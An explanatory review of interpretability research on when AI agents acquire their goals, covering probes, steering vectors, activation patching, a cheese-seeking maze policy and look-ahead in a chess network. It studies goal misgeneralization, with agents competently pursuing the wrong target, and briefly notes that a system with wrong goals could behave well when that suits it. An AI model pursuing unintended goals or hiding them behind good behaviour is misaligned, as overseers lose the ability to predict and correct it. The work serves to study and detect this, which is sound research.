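# Goal representations in AI agents at the start of an episode and after in-context adaptation

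## The question and the tools for answering it

A goal representation is a pattern in an AI system's internal activity that carries information about the outcome the system's choices aim at. Researchers look for these patterns in *agents*, systems that take a series of actions in an environment, because knowing an agent's goal helps predict what it will do in untested situations. The search is complicated by timing, since an agent that clearly pursues a goal may have had it before its first action or acquired it while acting.

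An agent in a room with a red ball and a blue ball walks to the red ball and receives a reward. An experimenter then moves the red ball to the far corner, and the agent follows it there. The agent may have been pursuing the red ball from its first step, or it may have started with no preference, reached the red ball by chance, and then remembered that doing so gives a reward. Either way, it would walk to the far corner. Moving the ball is a *perturbation*, a change an experimenter makes to see what the agent still pursues. Here it shows that the agent is heading for the ball rather than the ball's old location, but only at the time of the move, when the agent has already received its reward.

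### How an agent can pick up a goal while its weights stay fixed

An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes that rule. The network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed afterward. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes in turning an input into an action, so they change with every input. Some networks also have *memory*. A recurrent network carries some of its activations from one step to the next, and a language model takes all the preceding text as input each time it produces a word. An *episode* is one complete run at a task, starting with the agent's first observation.

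Memory is what makes the second story about the ball possible. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the weights so as to earn more reward. Every episode brought a new task from the same family, and the memory started afresh each time. Along with its observation, the network received its own last action and the reward that had followed. After training, the researchers froze the weights, and the networks still got better at each new task as the episode went on. They could do so because the action at step t depended on the whole history of observations x, actions a and rewards r:

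x₀, a₀, r₀, x₁, a₁, r₁, …, xₜ

*In-context adaptation* is a change in behaviour that comes from memory or accumulated input while the weights stay fixed. For language models, it is usually called in-context learning. *Episode start* is the moment after the first input and before any action or feedback, when the history in the formula contains only that input, x₀. Anything the network represents about its goal at that point must come from x₀ or from the weights.

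One of their tasks resembles the room with two balls. On each trial the agent saw two pictures side by side and selected one by turning towards it. One picture earned 1 point throughout the episode and the other lost 1 point, while their left and right positions changed at random. The researchers had kept the test pictures out of training, so the weights could not encode which one was rewarded, and the agent's first choice was a guess. From the second trial on, the trained agent always chose the rewarded picture, whether or not its first guess had been right. An observer who arrived at the third trial would see the agent follow one picture from side to side, and would have good reason to think it had held that goal all along. In other tasks, where the agent chose between levers that gave rewards at different rates, Wang and colleagues withheld the reward signal from the network's input, and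 the agent's choices fell to chance.

A better perturbation may not settle the matter, because the agent has to find out about the change somehow. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would have followed a different policy if their actions had led to different results. In its example, a mouse is on the middle one of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability drops to 0.1 and the mouse is aware of the change, it changes its rule and goes left. The mouse could become aware through repeated trials, but repeated trials are also a way of acquiring a goal. On this account, a trained policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, because it no longer adapts, while the training process that produced it is. A network with memory doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it adapts even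 though its weights are frozen.

Watching an agent's first move is sometimes enough to answer the question. With the two pictures, for example, first choices across many episodes would show no preference for the rewarded picture. But the first move is often weak evidence, because the routes to several targets may begin with the same corridor, and an agent that wanders at first may have no goal yet or may have one and be poor at reaching it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the second point more generally in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, where they note that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a missing goal. They add that a system with the wrong goals could behave well when doing so is useful to it. These ambiguities are the reasons for looking inside the network.

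### Three sources of a goal

If an agent starts an episode with only its weights and the first input, any goal it already holds came from one of them. It has yet to infer any other goal.

Goals in the input are the easiest to recognise, because the target is visible in the picture or named in a prompt. A goal in the weights comes from what training rewarded, and it can persist when nothing in the input indicates it. For example, a maze-solving network that learned to fetch cheese from the top-right region often heads for that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

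Other tasks require the agent to infer the goal. Wang and colleagues discuss an I-shaped maze whose goal object is hidden in one of four alcoves, a different one each episode. A trained agent with memory took about 100 steps to reach the object the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, did not get faster. *Metalearned Neural Memory* (2019) has a version in which reaching an invisible goal earns the agent 10 points and moves it to a random position, from which it must find its way back. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave an agent repeated attempts at one maze. It explored on the first attempt and usually went straight to the remembered target on the second, though it sometimes forgot the target and kept exploring. They call each attempt an episode, but this report counts the attempts together as one episode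 because the memory and the target both carry over. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes all such cases in the same form. A hidden context variable c stays fixed during the interaction while the state of the environment changes, and the agent must infer c as it goes. At the start, the agent can have at most a belief state, which is a set of probabilities over the possible values of c.

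A goal can come partly from the weights and partly from the input. An agent that walks to visible cheese gets the location from the input, but its tendency to approach cheese comes from the weights. Even the agent in the I-shaped maze starts with a trained habit of searching alcoves, though it doesn't yet know which alcove to go to. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent chose among eleven levers. Nine gave 1 point, one gave 5, and the last gave at most 1, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. The trained agent pulled the revealing lever first, giving up some immediate reward, and then pulled the 5-point lever for the rest of the episode. It had its goal at the start if the goal is "the best lever", but not if the goal is a specific lever, such as "lever four".

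*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) turns this difficulty into an objection to any attempt to identify an agent's goals. The paper argues that neither watching behaviour nor probing internal states can distinguish, for example, an agent directed at winning a tennis match from one directed at winning it by a certain margin, and that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well some formal model fits the system. The objection is strong against any claim to have found *the* goal of a network, but weaker against a claim about a quantity that the experimenter has fixed in advance, such as which of four alcoves holds the object. Experiments can test whether a probe recovers that quantity from the network's activations at a given step, and whether changing those activations alters the route. Every result is relative to the chosen quantity, so a study that uses the word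 "goal" without specifying its level of detail leaves the question of timing open.

### Probes, steering vectors and patches

Answering this question relies mainly on three tools. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can illustrate them with a network that has two activations, written h, and an agent that can go left or right towards a ball. When the ball is on the left, h = (2, 1).

A *linear probe* is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it as a measuring device that leaves the network's own training untouched. For each possible answer k the probe has a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes a score, the *logit*:

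logit for class k = wₖ · h + bₖ

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose training gives "left" the weights (1, 0) and constant 0, and "right" the weights (−1, 1) and constant 0.5. The logit for left is 2, and the logit for right is −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives left about 92 per cent. Linear probes are old by the standards of the field but still used. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses them as a baseline for newer designs. Its version averages the score over all positions in a text, which suits monitoring but would blur the distinction between an episode's first moment and its last, so a probe for the episode start has to take its activations from that moment alone.

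A *steering vector* v is something one adds to the activations to change behaviour, with a number α for the strength:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to obtain v is to subtract the activations in one run from those in another. If the same room without a ball gives h = (0.5, 1), then v = (2, 1) − (0.5, 1) = (1.5, 0). Suppose the next layer sends the agent left when the first activation exceeds 1, and otherwise right. Adding v with α = −1 yields h′ = (0.5, 1), and the agent goes right although the ball is still on the left. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, built a vector in this way from one maze with and without its cheese. Subtracting v from the run that produced it necessarily gives the activations for the room without a ball, so the test is more informative when the vector also works at later steps or in other rooms.

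*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". An experimenter runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one key fact, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites some chosen activations with the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for each part of the network that might matter.

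In the toy network, h = (−1, 3) when the ball is on the right, and the agent goes right. Replacing only the first activation with its value from the run with the ball on the left gives (2, 3), and the agent goes left. Replacing only the second gives (−1, 1), and the agent still goes right. The second activation also carries the ball's position, and a probe could tell the two rooms apart perfectly from it alone (1 for left, 3 for right), but the network uses only the first to determine the agent's direction.

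A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, while steering and patching can show that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that information can be present without being used. Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations and found that removing a property that a probe could decode accurately did not necessarily hurt performance much. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged activations in the direction a probe indicated and improved their model's performance on examples that tested subject-verb agreement. Since networks use decodable information in some cases but not others, each case needs its own intervention.

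Interventions can mislead too. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of copying activations. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activations are *sufficient* to restore it, while the reverse copy tests whether they are *necessary*. The results can differ when either of two components can do the job alone, because disrupting one changes nothing and each looks unnecessary. Language models do contain such backups. In a study by McGrath and colleagues that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. A patch to a single place that leaves behaviour unchanged is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use the information. An intervention can also cause the opposite error by pushing activations outside their normal range, where the network may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to its goal.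 *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input have this effect. A steering vector with a large α carries the same risk.

### What a probe cannot find, and what it may find wrongly

The quantity a probe is trained to predict must vary across the training examples. If the ball is on the left in every example, the best probe sets all its weights to zero and makes the constant for "left" large. It scores 100 per cent without using the activations, so the score doesn't show whether they encode the ball's position.

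This is awkward for goals that come from the weights, because such a goal is the same in every episode, so researchers have to create the variation themselves. They can change what the goal refers to, as Mini and colleagues did when they compared a maze with a copy whose top-right point was further up. Or they can compare several networks that acquired different goals in training. Steering vectors and patches need contrast just as much, because two runs with the same goal have no difference in goal to add or copy. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". The patch can locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will miss any that handle political leaders in general, because both prompts involve those equally.

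Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it was of no use to the models. Probes could still learn to predict the property. A successful probe therefore does not show that representing a property was useful during training, let alone that the property affects what the network does. A failed probe is also limited evidence, because the researcher must choose the property beforehand. Failing to find one candidate goal provides no information about another that nobody labeled.

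When a probe does succeed, there are two deflating explanations to rule out. The activations may simply pass the input along: if the ball is visible, its position will be readable a layer or two into the network whether or not anything later uses it. Or the probe may do the computation itself. A large enough probe that receives the layout of a maze could learn to solve mazes, and its output would look like a plan the network had made. (A *plan* is the set of future actions the agent represents as its way to the goal. It can change while the goal stays the same.)

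There are three basic baselines for a probe's score. The lowest is the score from always giving the most common answer. If the ball is on the left in 80 per cent of episodes, a probe that scores 80 per cent has learned nothing from the activations. The second is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses it to judge how much of a probe's success reflects what the agent represents and how much the probe has learned to compute itself. The third is a probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Belinkov notes that a classifier can decode a good deal of information even from random features, so only the margin above this baseline can be credited to training.

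Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov's review also covers, add a check on the probe itself. They train it on randomised labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. A probe that scored 88 per cent on the real labels and 60 per cent on the random ones would have a *selectivity* of 28 points. Linear probes tend to score well on this measure and more complex ones badly, which is a good part of the case for keeping probes simple. However, a linear probe will miss whatever the network encodes non-linearly. Arghal and colleagues instead compare probes of several sizes, because if the probe itself were solving the task, bigger probes should keep doing better.

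What a probe's score shows depends on where the goal comes from. If the goal is visible in the input, a probe on the raw input may also do well, so decoding the goal at the start shows little, and nearly all the evidence must come from interventions. If the agent has yet to infer the goal, no probe should do better at the start than always guessing the most common answer, because the information isn't available yet. A probe that does better points to a leak in the experiment, such as a feature of the first observation that reveals the target's location.

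### Three questions for every case

Applied to a particular agent, the question about timing divides into three:

1. Is the objective decodable at the episode start, before any action or feedback, and by more than the baselines allow?
2. Does the network use it, so that changing those activations changes what the agent does?
3. Is it the same after adaptation, once the agent has had feedback or the experimenter has moved something?

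The third question covers two kinds of change that are easy to confuse. The agent's objective may change, as when it gives up one target for another. Or the objective may stay the same while the network comes to encode it differently, in which case a probe fitted at the start will fail later because it doesn't transfer across time. In the room with two balls, a yes to the first two questions would favour the explanation that the agent was pursuing the red ball from the start. If instead the red ball becomes decodable only after the first reward, and patching its representation at that point redirects the agent, the agent got the goal from the episode.

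## A maze-solving network: the cheese and the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese appeared only in or near the top-right corner, so each network could have learned to seek either the cheese or the corner. The cheese is visible in every picture the network receives, but nothing marks the corner, so a goal of reaching the corner could only come from the weights.

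The researchers were looking for *goal misgeneralization*, which happens when an agent in an unfamiliar environment stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. A mouse that gets stuck in a new maze has lost some of its capability. A mouse that walks efficiently to an empty corner has kept it, and still earns nothing. To make the distinction formal, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. The first is that the agent was pursuing some objective R. They average the probability of the path over a range of objectives, weighting each by its prior probability η(R):

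p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The second explanation, p_device(τ), averages in the same way over rules that turn observations into actions without any objective. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ). In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of more than 0.99 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was an agent. It gave about 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and wandered at random when started elsewhere. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for the mazes the team watched where the mouse went instead.

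In the simplest maze experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the team put it at random locations, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained 15 networks with the cheese anywhere in the top-right n × n squares, for n from 1 to 15. Networks trained with a wider region were better at finding cheese placed at random, but the corner still influenced where they went until the region was quite large.

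The discussion under a 2023 post by Mini and colleagues explains why the intermediate networks might acquire both tendencies. If the cheese is always in the same square, the mouse can earn the reward just by going there. If the cheese may be in any of 25 squares, going to the top-right region brings the mouse close, but it still has to find the cheese.

Mini and colleagues chose the network with the 5 × 5 region for their study. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

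### Predicting where the mouse will go

The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start together and split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They sampled 10,000 mazes and kept those with a decision square and with cheese outside the 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239 runs. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression using three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of the runs set aside for testing.

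The three distances were the straight line from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight line from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and without it the accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent. In one maze the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. How strongly the cheese attracts the mouse therefore seems to depend on the corner, which makes it hard to describe the network as choosing between two separate goals.

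Mini and colleagues put more emphasis on the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. This distance would not affect an agent that only counted steps, so they infer that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Dropping the straight-line distance from the regression reduced the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, because it overlaps heavily with the number of steps. When the team ran the same regression on 13 of the networks, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero for three and had the opposite sign for another. The coefficient for the distance between the cheese and the corner was negative for all 13.

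None of the three distances changes while the mouse walks, so someone who had only the first picture could make the same prediction as the regression. This is some evidence that the network's tendencies were in place at the start of the episode, but it concerns behaviour and doesn't show what the network represents. The regression also leaves many runs unexplained. Some of these may be due to chance, since the mouse's moves are drawn from probabilities that the network outputs. Others suggest that "cheese" and "corner" are incomplete descriptions. In some mazes the mouse goes to neither, and in one it came within three squares of the cheese and then left for the corner.

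### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a *channel*. Because the same filter is applied at every position, when an object moves in the image, the activations it produces shift in the grid too. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, for a total of 32,768.

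Mini and colleagues inspected these channels visually. Among those that changed when they removed the cheese from the picture, they noticed that channel 55 had positive values at the cheese's location and negative values elsewhere. When they set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese, and its other behaviour seemed unaffected. They then inspected the other channels and found eleven in total that followed the cheese as they moved it around a maze.

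The team did not train a probe to find these channels, so there is no score to compare with the baselines. A high score would have added little anyway, because the cheese is visible in the input. The team had to intervene on the channels to show that they affect the network's behavior.

They used a form of activation patching called resampling, replacing the activations of the eleven channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this shouldn't change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved there.

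Across 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese in a different location changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same location. This is good evidence that the network uses these channels for the cheese's location. The first figure should be well below 100 per cent, because even moving the real cheese would often leave the best action unchanged, for example when both locations lie along the same corridor. The second would be close to zero if the channels carried only the location, so they probably carry a little other information too.

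A second measurement was less favourable. For 30 mazes, the team calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged over every free square:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same location | Cheese in a random location |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the team had predicted, the cheese's location mattered when resampling the cheese-tracking channels but hardly mattered for the others. However, resampling the cheese-tracking channels still had most of its effect when the location matched, and this effect was larger than that of resampling the other channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they expected. They suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general, and that averaging over the whole maze can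 hide large changes at a few important squares. The second point is a reason to give more weight to the measurement at decision squares, where a different action can change the mouse's route.

### Moving the target with one activation

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false location into the channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a maze square they had chosen, and let the network run as usual from there. The mouse often went towards that square instead of the real cheese. It did not always do so, just as the unmodified network doesn't always go for the cheese. The team had tuned the value by hand on one maze, but the edit also worked on others.

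To measure the effect, they took the cheese out of the maze and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk directly from its starting square to each other square. A long path has more steps at which the mouse can go wrong, so they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at each step:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average per-step probability of a correct move of 0.647 across all the squares that could be targeted. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. At these rates, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3 per cent and 2.6 per cent of the time, respectively. It could still reach the target more often than that, because it can correct a wrong move.

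The edits worked best for squares near the mouse's usual route from the bottom left to the top right. They raised the path probability at every distance from that route, but squares far away from it remained hard to reach. In the discussion under the post, a member of the team guessed, without calculating it, that editing about eleven activations would succeed around half the time for the top left and 14 per cent of the time for the bottom right. The mouse therefore still tends towards the top right while the experimenter edits the cheese's location, as we would expect if that tendency comes from a different part of the computation.

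Putting real cheese in the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for finding cheese, which they did not identify. This is plausible, but the edits may also have worked less well because they poorly imitate the activations that real cheese produces. The effects also varied among the eleven channels. Editing channel 88 had an effect very similar to editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

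### Two vectors, each of which works in one direction

The team also built two steering vectors at the same layer. Writing A for the activations, and with the mouse at its starting square in every case:

cheese vector = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

top-right vector = A(maze with a path opened to the extreme top right) − A(original maze)

In many mazes the mouse can't get to the extreme top-right square because there are walls in the way. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when the highest square it could reach there was closer to the extreme corner. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, built the vector from this observation and described it in a separate post. (A formula in the main text of the paper has the subtraction the other way round, but the paper's appendix and Turner's post agree on the order given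 here.)

Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector in the same run produced both effects.

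Subtracting the cheese vector is guaranteed to work only at the starting square, so the results from later squares are the informative ones. Adding random numbers of a similar size to the activations made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect isn't due to disturbing the network in general.

However, a comment under the post suggests that a vector from the first step may work at later steps simply because the cheese has stayed where it was. If the cheese vector were calculated on the pixels of the image instead of on activations, it would contain only the cheese, and subtracting it from any later image would remove the cheese perfectly, wherever the mouse had gone. Halfway through a convolutional network, each activation still depends mostly on a nearby part of the image, so the activations around the cheese should be nearly the same at later steps, unless the mouse is close to the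 cheese.

The team's other results mostly support this explanation. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. A vector from one maze worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same location, and generally failed otherwise. Grietzer suggested that the vector affects whether the network can "see" cheese in a particular place. This would also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network has already detected the cheese and a stronger signal may not change its decision.

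The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Turner found that a vector from one maze could pull the mouse to the corner of another, although in one transfer it seemed to push the mouse up and then right without reaching the corner. Doubling or halving the vector sometimes changed the strength of the effect, and at 20 times its normal size the behaviour broke down. A vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the centre of a larger one. Small mazes have padding around them in the picture, so the vector may encode a place in the picture where a path is open. If so, it resembles the cheese vector more than its name suggests, and adding it makes the network respond to an opening that isn't there. Turner, however, thinks that the network represents how much priority to give the corner and that the vector raises that priority. He says he doesn't know why subtracting the vector fails.

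### The location of an object, or an objective?

Another commenter on the post asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to find cheese, when it might only represent where the agent believes the cheese is. If we move the cheese, the agent's information about its location has to change, whether or not the agent is trying to reach it. The same is true of objects that an agent avoids. In earlier work that Mini and colleagues cite, Hilton and colleagues made small edits that blinded a network to objects in a platform game, including hazards such as buzzsaws.

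The team replied that a motivation must be made up of simpler operations, and that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that is normally where the cheese is. They added that different channels seem to make the mouse pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The commenter accepted that changing the agent's belief can redirect it, but doubted that this would give reliable control over an agent with more complicated plans. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about the empirical question of whether the channels contain anything about the mouse's choice to pursue the cheese, in addition to the cheese's location.

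In the resampling experiment, copying these channels' activations between mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the most likely action in only 11 per cent of cases. If the channels encoded the choice between the cheese and the corner, their activations would differ between a maze where the mouse goes for the cheese and one where it ignores it, even with the cheese in the same place. Copying them across would then tend to change what the mouse does. The result that identifies these channels as cheese-tracking therefore also suggests that they mostly contribute the cheese's location, and that the choice probably happens later in the network.

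A July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, looked at the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels there can be interpreted simply as a direction to move in: up, right, down or left. When the cheese is inside the 5 × 5 region, the directions lead to it, and when it is outside, they often lead to the top right instead. Some components support the step towards the cheese and others the step towards the corner, and the post reports that the mouse takes the step with the larger total. The author presents this as a modest course project. The result fits well with a network that represents the cheese's location halfway through and chooses between the cheese and the corner near the end, but the channels in the last layer represent the next move, which is closer to one step of a plan than to an objective.

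The evidence for a corner goal is weaker still. Mini and colleagues found no set of channels for the corner comparable to the eleven for the cheese, so the evidence is limited to behaviour and the top-right vector. In some mazes, the unmodified mouse turns down into a dead end below the corner, which would be odd if its goal were the corner itself. It may instead have learned something more like "go up and to the right".

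Langosco and colleagues show how an experiment can distinguish between descriptions of this kind. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When the coin was later placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end, so its goal could have been either to reach the wall or to go right. They then made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network's second output, the *critic*, estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin, so a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

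### Later experiments with mazes

Later papers have mostly used similar mazes to study training, and have not repeated the channel experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives a language model the mouse's routes and the maze as a grid of numbers, and asks it to assess how the agent will generalise. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the environment with a simpler layout and the cheese in the top-left corner, and traces the original idea to a 2019 proposal by Evan Hubinger.

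The most relevant new evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The researchers trained 108 convolutional agents to reach objects of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one training stage, and others had a second stage with a different target. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, where training had not determined which one it should choose. They tested 276 different pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair.

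The choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting. Preferences from the first stage of training also tended to persist after the second, even for features that the second target did not have. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

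These results support the behavioural side of the earlier work, since they show agents bringing stable preferences into an unfamiliar maze. They also show that a goal in the weights may come from an earlier stage of training rather than the latest one. It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

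### A policy without memory

The network that Mini and colleagues studied has no memory of earlier steps, so it chooses each action from the current image alone, unlike the recurrent agents of Wang and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues built it from an existing architecture but left out the recurrent parts. According to their list of settings, they also didn't use frame stacking, which gives a network a few recent images along with the current one.

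In-context adaptation is therefore impossible for this network. If the mouse reaches the corner and finds nothing there, the network can't record the fact, because it always gives the same action probabilities for the same picture. If an experimenter moves the cheese while the mouse is halfway through the maze and the mouse turns round to follow it, the network is only responding to the changed picture, even though the mouse appears to be adjusting to new information. The network would respond in the same way if the cheese had been there from the start.

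Because the network has no memory, any pull towards the corner must have been in its weights before the episode began.

It also limits what we can learn from the steering vectors. Both come from the first step and still work later, but for this network the only difference between an early step and a later one is where the mouse appears in the picture. Their success is therefore weak evidence that goal representations stay the same throughout an episode. In a recurrent network, the activations at step 40 could also depend on the previous 39 steps, and a vector from the first step might no longer work.

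## A chess network: future moves read from a single position

The maze network's input showed the cheese it was heading for, but a chess position doesn't show the players' future moves, so a network that represents them must have computed them. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for representations of such moves inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

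Leela normally combines its network with a tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied the policy network alone, which gives a probability for every legal move after a single pass through its layers. A bot that plays this way, using a slightly smaller version of the network, has reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, clearly below the best human players but far above most amateurs. The network might play this well because it uses *look-ahead*, which means taking into account the moves it would make later. Or it might rely on rules of thumb about the current position, such as that a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually well placed.

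Leela is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each piece of text. At the end, it computes the logit for a move from only two of these lists, those for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the *target square*). Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers might similarly store future moves on their squares.

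The original network receives the current position and the seven before it. The earlier positions usually had little effect on its output, but sometimes they changed it a lot, for reasons the team could not identify. So the team trained the network a little further, until it behaved the same with or without the history, and then gave it only the current position. It played as well as before. For this version, every position is the start of an episode, even at move 40, because the network receives nothing from earlier in the game.

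### From 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and the best line of play that follows. They count each player's turn as one move, so the solver plays the first and third moves and the opponent plays the second. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

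To find positions where look-ahead was likely, they applied three filters:

- A much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, had to find the puzzle difficult. They dropped a puzzle if this network gave more than 10 per cent probability to any of the solver's moves.
- Leela had to solve it, giving at least 50 per cent to each of the solver's moves.
- The opponent's reply had to be obvious, with at least 50 per cent from the small network.

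(Two later papers that reuse the procedure give the small network's thresholds as 5 and 70 per cent.) About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

There is a good reason for each filter. If Leela fails a puzzle, for example, it may be looking ahead along some other line, and the researchers wouldn't know which moves to look for. But the results apply only to difficult positions with a forced continuation that Leela gets right, and the researchers don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. The filters also raised the share of sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17 per cent.

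The second filter also limits what we can learn about timing. Leela computes the later move from scratch, and the filter excluded every puzzle in which it would have played a different one. So if a probe decodes "rook to h4" from the first position and Leela plays that move two turns later, the match doesn't show that Leela stuck to a plan.

### Patching the square of a later move

Activation patching required a second version of each position. The team generated many small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that led Leela to stop choosing the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network's evaluation of it. These changes alter a detail that matters for the tactics but that simple rules of thumb mostly don't capture.

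They then patched activations from the changed position into the run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, where p is its probability:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the team took the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's target and the square they had changed. The average reduction was 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. This comparison is demanding because it uses the largest effect among 61 squares each time.

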